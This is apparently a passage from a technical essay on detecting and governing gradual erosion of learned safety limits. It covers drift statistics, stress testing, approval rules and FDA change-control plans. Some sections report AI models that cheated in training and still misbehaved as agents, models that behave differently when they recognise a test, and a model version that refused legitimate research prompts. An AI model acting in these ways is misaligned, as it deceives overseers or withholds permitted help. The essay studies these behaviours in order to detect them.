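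Drug regulators call this *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update could be up to 5 points worse on one measure of accuracy if it was better on another. The table shows the final sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software identifies.

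| Comparison required for approval | Updates that steadily worsen | Updates that improve, then alternately worsen and improve |
|---|---|---|
| With the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| With the first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| With every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version allowed a steady decline. Comparing it only with the first version prevented that, but allowed the software to lose later gains. Comparing it with every approved version avoided both problems but slowed improvement somewhat. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3 per cent under this rule and 77.1 per cent under the latest-version rule.

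The simulations mostly assumed stable conditions. When shifting conditions kept changing which version was better, even the strictest rule approved bad updates, and final sensitivity was 63 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for software that was never updated.

### How small a change can a probe set show?

A small probe set can miss a large change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources it didn't need, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points.

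The self-interest test had 30 questions, each worded six ways. It could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered well. In less consistent models, the change had to be about 6.5 to 11 points. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them, but the overall score did not move.

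### The cumulative-sum test

Engineers can detect smaller changes by adding up evidence over time. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, describe it as a score Z that starts at zero and changes after every observation x:

> Z ← max(0, Z + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

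Here p₀(x) is the probability of the observation before the change, and p₁(x) is its probability afterwards. The test raises an alarm when Z reaches a chosen level h.

Suppose the first version of a constraint misses 1 per cent of probes, and engineers want to know if that rises to 2 per cent. Each miss adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, to the score. Each correctly blocked probe changes it by ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.010. At the old miss rate, the score tends to fall and stays near zero. At the new rate, its average rise per probe is:

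> 0.02 × 0.6931 − 0.98 × 0.01015 ≈ 0.0039

With h at 5, detection takes about 5/0.0039, or 1,300, probes. By a more cautious bound from Flynn and Yoo, the average delay is at most about 1,900 probes.

If real dangerous situations occur once in 10,000 actions, collecting the same evidence from them would take about 13 million actions. Either way, the alarm comes after about 26 misses. In the warehouse, each miss means that a robot passed someone too fast, whereas misses on probes harm nobody.

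This version of the test is poor at detecting smaller changes. The score climbs steadily only if the miss rate exceeds about 1.4 per cent, so a constraint whose miss rate rose to 1.3 per cent could go unnoticed for a long time. Engineers also have to keep p₀ at the first version's miss rate. Re-estimating it after each update would bring back the problem of comparing each version with its predecessor.

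The calculation assumes that each probe is a new random draw from a large pool or a simulator. If a constraint always returns the same result for the same case, repeating a small probe set adds no evidence, and comparing the two versions case by case is better.

Raising the alarm level h reduces false alarms. Flynn and Yoo's bound guarantees an average of at least eʰ probes before a false alarm, which is only 148 when h is 5. The bound is very loose here, since a standard approximation gives about 60,000. Raising h to 13.8 increases the guaranteed average to about a million probes, while detection still takes only about 3,500.

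### Checking after every probe

However high the alarm level, a CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. Tests based on betting can instead limit the chance of ever raising one. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the miss rate has risen to 2 per cent. Each miss doubles the gambler's money, and each correctly blocked probe multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the miss rate is still 1 per cent, the average multiplier is:

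> 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The bet is therefore fair, and the gambler can't expect to profit unless something has changed. Statisticians call the gambler's total an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off falsely, however often engineers check.

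The logarithm of the gambler's money is the CUSUM score without the reset at zero, so losses build up while the old rate holds. After 10,000 probes at the old rate, the logarithm has fallen to about −31, and recovering that loss takes about 8,000 probes at the new rate.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) largely solves this by dividing the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times. Not knowing when a change will happen then delays detection roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the waiting time. After 10,000 quiet probes, that logarithm is about 9.2, which means some 2,400 extra probes in this example. The paper also proves that no method with the same protection against false alarms can avoid a delay of this order.

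The gambler's bet needs a known miss rate, whereas *conformal test martingales* need only a score for each case, such as the robot's remaining distance after an emergency stop. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which ranks each new score among earlier ones, as conformal inference does. Betting on unusually low ranks shouldn't make money unless something has changed.

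The comparison scores also have to stay fixed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) warns that if new scores are continually added to the comparison group, scores from after a change make later ones look normal. A fixed group is only a sample, so Liu and colleagues apply a small penalty to every bet to allow for sampling error.

Prinster and colleagues' method reduces unnecessary alarms by adapting to mild changes, such as a hospital seeing more young patients. It still raises an alarm for harmful changes. But if a monitor also adapted to changes in the constraint's verdicts, it could hide the erosion that engineers want to find.

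### Producing rare dangers on purpose

These tests need a supply of dangerous cases. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for them in a simulator. The learner controls disturbances, such as sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) gives its task as:

> choose the disturbances that maximise the probability of the whole sequence, subject to the sequence ending in failure

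The first condition keeps the search from returning absurd accidents. Engineers could repeat the search for each version in the same simulator. If the most likely failure becomes more probable, either the constraint has loosened or the policy has become worse at avoiding danger.

Uesato and colleagues measured how much a guided search can reduce the number of test episodes needed to find a failure. Their simulated humanoid had to stand without falling, and it failed about once in 110,000 random episodes. They trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. The search repeatedly drew a batch of starting positions and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. It found a failure after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. In a driving simulator, the search needed about 200 times fewer episodes.

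Retrying the starting positions that had made the humanoid fall during training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. A probe set that contains only old accidents may therefore be a weak test of a system that has already learned from them.

A guided search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test case a weight:

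> weight = probability of the case in real use / probability of the case in the test

Suppose workers crouch in 1 of every 10,000 real passes, but engineers make them crouch in half of 1,000 simulated passes. The engineers then weight each crouching case by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the robot fails in 10 of those cases and in no others, its estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in a million. Random testing would take an average of 500,000 passes to produce one failure.

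The estimate becomes unreliable if the test rarely includes a case that is common in real use, because a single failure could then get a very large weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), which tests candidate safe sets for controllers, avoids this by mixing in cases from ordinary use. If these make up a tenth of the test cases, no weight can exceed 10.

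Jones and colleagues forecast rare language model failures from the riskiest requests in a small test. They estimate how likely each request is to produce the failure, transform the ten highest probabilities so that they fall roughly on a straight line, and extend the line to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. They assume that the test requests resemble those in real use.

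Guided searches can also miss new kinds of failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their search won't work if the new agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. An update that erodes a limit could introduce such failures.

### What tests of released models have found

Providers sometimes change released models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 online access points to language models every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method is cheap because it tracks only the probabilities that a model gives to a single token, but it can't show whether a change made the model less safe. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies using these models run their own safety tests and block any update that fails.

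Tests that repeat the same prompts on successive models have found drift in both directions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four developers on 726 prompts designed to elicit harm. Harmful replies became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, but slightly less common in the other two families.

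The size of the increase is unclear. Ford and colleagues report an overall rise of 8 per cent for the GPT models, but the rates they give for each generation rose from about 5 to about 27 per cent. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which may explain part of the change.

*RefusalBench* (2026) gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts about biological research and found drift towards caution. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered, and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of a result this one-sided would be about 1 in 4 million. The extra refusals affected legitimate research and did not improve the detection of harmful requests.

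Other models have changed little. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them, even over several generations.

Data from real conversations are harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) followed 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about their health. It flagged safety concerns in 19.0 per cent of their conversations with GPT-5 and 27.8 per cent of those with GPT-5.1. Because the GPT-5.1 conversations took place later, the study can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of timing. It concludes only that risk did not decline.

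### How a monitor can fail

A probe set becomes less reliable once it influences training. Engineers might put the same near misses in the probe set and the replay buffer, or use the probe set to choose which version to release. Suppose 20 candidate versions each have a true miss rate of 2 per cent, with independent errors. If engineers test them all on 1,000 probes and release the best, its measured miss rate will be about 1.2 per cent by luck. To measure its true rate, they need a second set that they haven't used to choose between versions.

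Training on similar cases can have the same effect. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Probes also go out of date, or omit a problem from the start. A set collected before the warehouse robots began towing trolleys contains no trolleys. The GPT-4o update passed its launch tests partly because none of them measured flattery. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. If misses rise on the fresh set, the new cases may be harder, so engineers should also run the first version of the model on them, which means keeping that model as well as its scores.

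A monitor that learns from the same data as the constraint may drift with it. Suppose a network trained on recent passes classifies which passes were dangerous. If a long quiet period lowers both the network's estimate of danger and the constraint's, their estimates will still match while the limit erodes. Freezing the monitor prevents this. Kaplan similarly argues that when one language model is used to judge two versions of another, keeping the judge fixed largely cancels out its biases in the comparison, unless the judge can't detect any of the change.

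Tests can also miss drift if they run the model with different settings from those used in deployment. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's score for declining unneeded resources and power was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points.

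A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it studied. But recognition doesn't always affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent. In Kaplan's experiments, drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, though Kaplan doesn't rule out an effect.

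Comparing later versions with the first can still reveal erosion if all versions behave better in tests than in use by the same amount. The comparison becomes misleading if later versions are better at recognising tests and adjust their behaviour accordingly, because they could appear safer without being safer.

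## Who or what should be allowed to loosen a limit?

A learning method produces new versions of a constraint, and a separate rule can decide whether each version takes effect. The warehouse robot can then learn from every pass without immediately acting on what it has learned. Engineers can build such a rule in several ways and can combine these approaches.

### Tightening without permission

One option is to let the system tighten its limit immediately, but require new evidence and a person's approval before loosening it. This makes sense because a near miss is strong evidence of danger, while a pass without incident is very weak evidence of safety. Loosening the limit by mistake may also injure someone, whereas tightening it by mistake only wastes time.

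For a single speed limit, the system just keeps the lower of the current and proposed values. A neural network is harder to handle, because one update can forbid harmless actions in one aisle and permit dangerous ones in another. The system can solve this by keeping every version since the last approval and permitting an action only if all of them do:

> permitted actions = S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₜ

S₀ is the safe set that people approved, and the others come from later updates. No update can then add an action.

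The drawback is that mistaken restrictions accumulate. Suppose the robot re-estimates its limit every month, and the estimates vary around 1.0 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it always keeps the lowest estimate so far, its limit will fall to about 0.84 after a year and 0.77 after five years, although nothing has changed.

A similar problem appears in *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that approves or rejects updates to medical AI. One test model outlined brain tumours on scans, and each new version had to match the score of the last released one. The seventh version scored 0.742, where 1 is a perfect outline. The system then rejected all five later versions, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723, although each was above the original safety floor of 0.676. Yet scores on newly arriving scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931 between the seventh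 and eleventh versions. Afdideh and colleagues regard the rejections as protection against unnoticed decline. But if the 0.742 was partly luck, a standard that can only rise will hold later versions to a lucky score and block useful updates.

People may also switch off a limit that keeps tightening, which could be worse than loosening it modestly. People readily remove checks that interrupt them. Many Claude Code users, for example, let some commands run without approval. A milder design would give every automatic tightening a review date, when an engineer must confirm or cancel it.

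### A fixed outer limit

Engineers can instead set an outer limit that learning can't change, and let the learned limit move freely inside it:

> permitted actions = outer limit ∩ latest learned safe set

Only the latest learned version of the limit applies, so a later update can undo a mistaken tightening. AutoSafe's fixed boundary works this way, as does SafeAdapt's certified box for a network's weights.

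The braking formula could supply the warehouse robot's outer limit, but the usual figure of 1.2 metres per second for a person 2.1 metres away becomes too high as the tyres wear. It would be better to calculate the limit from the weakest braking that engineers will accept before taking a robot out of service. If they set that at 1.8 metres per second squared instead of 2, the outer limit is about 1.13 metres per second.

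An outer limit can also be too coarse. The formula assumes anyone nearby might walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, so it would slow the robot even beside someone working behind a fixed barrier. No comparable formula exists for a language model's refusals. A developer could list requests the model must always decline, but the list would not protect against harmful requests it left out.

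### A total allowance for change

A learned limit can still erode inside a loose outer limit. To prevent this, engineers can cap the total change since the first approved version, using a probe set of known dangerous cases:

> number of probes that the first version blocked and the new version permits ≤ A

The cap counts individual probes because the overall share blocked can hide erosion. If an update starts blocking ten probes and stops blocking ten others, the share stays the same, but the robot has ten new ways to hurt someone. The cap still allows sound relaxation, since every probe is dangerous and permitting more harmless actions therefore uses up none of the allowance.

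Afdideh and colleagues tested a fixed reference on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version identified 72.3 per cent of cases. Their system sent an update for clinical review if the updated model identified less than 66 per cent of cases, or if its rate was more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's. After they deliberately contaminated the training data, the rate fell to 70.2 per cent. A system with only the 66 per cent floor would have approved the update, but theirs sent it to review because the rate was 2.1 points below the first version's.

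However, the full system approved the next version, which identified only 69.7 per cent, while raising a separate alarm that the model already in use was at risk. The floor and the fixed reference alone would have sent the new version to review. Replacing a failing model quickly can be sensible, but an urgent replacement can then bypass the allowance.

Once the allowance runs out, loosening the limit further needs a new approval, which also sets a new reference. If approvals are easy to get, the limit can creep just as it would if engineers compared each version only with the previous one.

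### Releases that engineers can reverse

Engineers can also give every update a version number, try it on a few robots first and keep the previous version ready to restore. These steps limit the harm from a bad update, but only if someone notices the problem, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-4o.

Restoring the earlier constraint may not undo the effects of loosening it. A policy trained under the looser limit will keep trying the actions it learned there, and an agent may have saved notes about them. Engineers therefore need to store the policy, threshold and memory with each version of the constraint so they can restore them together.

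The old version may also be no safer than the new one if the world has changed. Afdideh and colleagues' most serious case is when the proposed update fails its tests and the released model is also at risk. A warehouse robot in that position needs a third option, such as a very low speed that doesn't depend on either version.

### A request to pass people faster

Suppose a warehouse manager asks to raise the robot's limit from 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second when a person is 2.1 metres away. The robot's clean record can't justify the increase, because it contains no passes at 1.1 metres per second.

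According to the braking formula, the robot would have about 18 centimetres to spare at the new speed. Engineers can check this on a closed floor by moving a dummy into the robot's path. If the distance to spare follows a normal distribution, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 requires the average to be 3.1 standard deviations above zero. With an average of 18 centimetres, the standard deviation must be below about 6 centimetres. A few hundred stops would measure the standard deviation fairly well, whereas checking the failure rate by counting successful stops would take about 3,000. But real failures may be more common than a normal distribution predicts, so the tests should include heavy loads, worn tyres and damp floors.

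The higher speed also leaves less margin for brake wear. At 1.0 metre per second, the robot can lose 24 per cent of its braking force and still stop in time, but at 1.1 it can lose only 13 per cent. Approval should therefore depend on regular brake tests.

The manager benefits from faster deliveries, so someone else should make the decision, preferably a safety engineer who doesn't report to that manager. The manager has to show that 1.1 is safe. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, this burden of proof was reversed, and engineers were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

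The log should contain:

- the old and new versions of the danger estimate and the threshold, so that engineers can later tell which one changed
- all test results, including failures
- the dangerous probes that the new version permits, and how much of the total allowance remains
- the loads, tyres and aisles that the approval covers
- the name of the person who approved the change, and the date when the approval expires

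The robot should return to the safer speed of 1.0 automatically, without anyone's permission, if its braking falls below 1.8 metres per second squared, if a real emergency stop leaves much less room than the tests predicted, or if the approval for the higher speed expires. A later request for 1.2 would exceed the outer limit of 1.13.

### Change control plans for medical AI

US law has a similar procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has exempted changes described in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

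The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts for AI-enabled devices:

1. A *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make, and says whether software or people will put them into effect.
2. A *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
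3. An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, supporting another make of scanner, or improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device is already approved for. The device must keep its original intended use. Plans may include automatic updates, and the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for them.

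One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles loosening a safety limit. Intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The retrained software could miss real emergencies, so the plan permits the change only if false alarms fall significantly and the share of emergencies detected stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

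Suppose the original version detects 95 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. Even if the new version also detects 95 per cent in testing, the manufacturer needs a sample of about 320 emergencies to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version's true detection rate is above 93 per cent. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

In the example, a retrained version also learns to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no tests for it. By the same logic, a plan for the warehouse robot could cover a small increase in speed but not a new job towing trolleys.

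The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a manufacturer can't resolve a version's test failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for rolling back an update. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

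A manufacturer has already used this procedure for Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

The reference can change, however. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes made under its plan. But once the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes those changes, the changed device can become the reference. Creep is therefore still possible, but only through steps that the FDA reviews.

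### The rules in 2026

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent) had one. The study's researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Seventy-two per cent of the plans covered all four elements the study looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users.

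*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), similarly limits plans to specific changes within the device's original intended use. It also says that revising a plan will probably require new authorisation. Without that requirement, a manufacturer could loosen the limits on changes to its device by rewriting the plan.

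The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea beyond medicine, and could affect robots whose safety software the law classes as high-risk. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined and documented them at the first assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be, and Afdideh and colleagues say the EU still has no equivalent of the American procedure.

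Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan because its outputs vary so much. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. One option, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), is to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. By November, the FDA had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, RAPS's *GenAI* reports.

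That trade works only if monitoring can detect a gradual decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues that examined 943 adverse events involving AI devices and found the FDA's reporting system inadequate for judging the devices' safety. A slow loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so it never enters the database.

### When approvals become routine

All these designs depend on people examining requests carefully, but few of Anthropic's paid testers did. After 50 or more requests, the testers rejected only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands.

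A second reviewer wouldn't help much. Two people who each independently reject 5 per cent of dangerous requests would together stop just under 10 per cent. An automated check helps far more. Anthropic's classifier missed 11 per cent of the same commands, and adding a human reviewer with the testers' average rejection rate would cut that to about 9.5 per cent if the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the classifier's.

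These figures probably overstate the problem for safety limits. The testers were approving individual commands while doing other work, whereas an engineer reviewing a higher speed limit would have test results and more time. But careful procedures can also become routine, as the shuttle's repeated launch waivers did.

A change control plan reduces the number of decisions people must make by having reviewers examine the limits and tests once, instead of reviewing every update. This lets them focus on the most important choices, but a mistake in the plan can affect every update made under it.

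Organisations can also test their reviewers by occasionally planting a dangerous request among the real ones, with a safeguard that prevents it from taking effect. If a reviewer approves it, someone else should re-examine the real requests that reviewer has approved since last catching a planted one.
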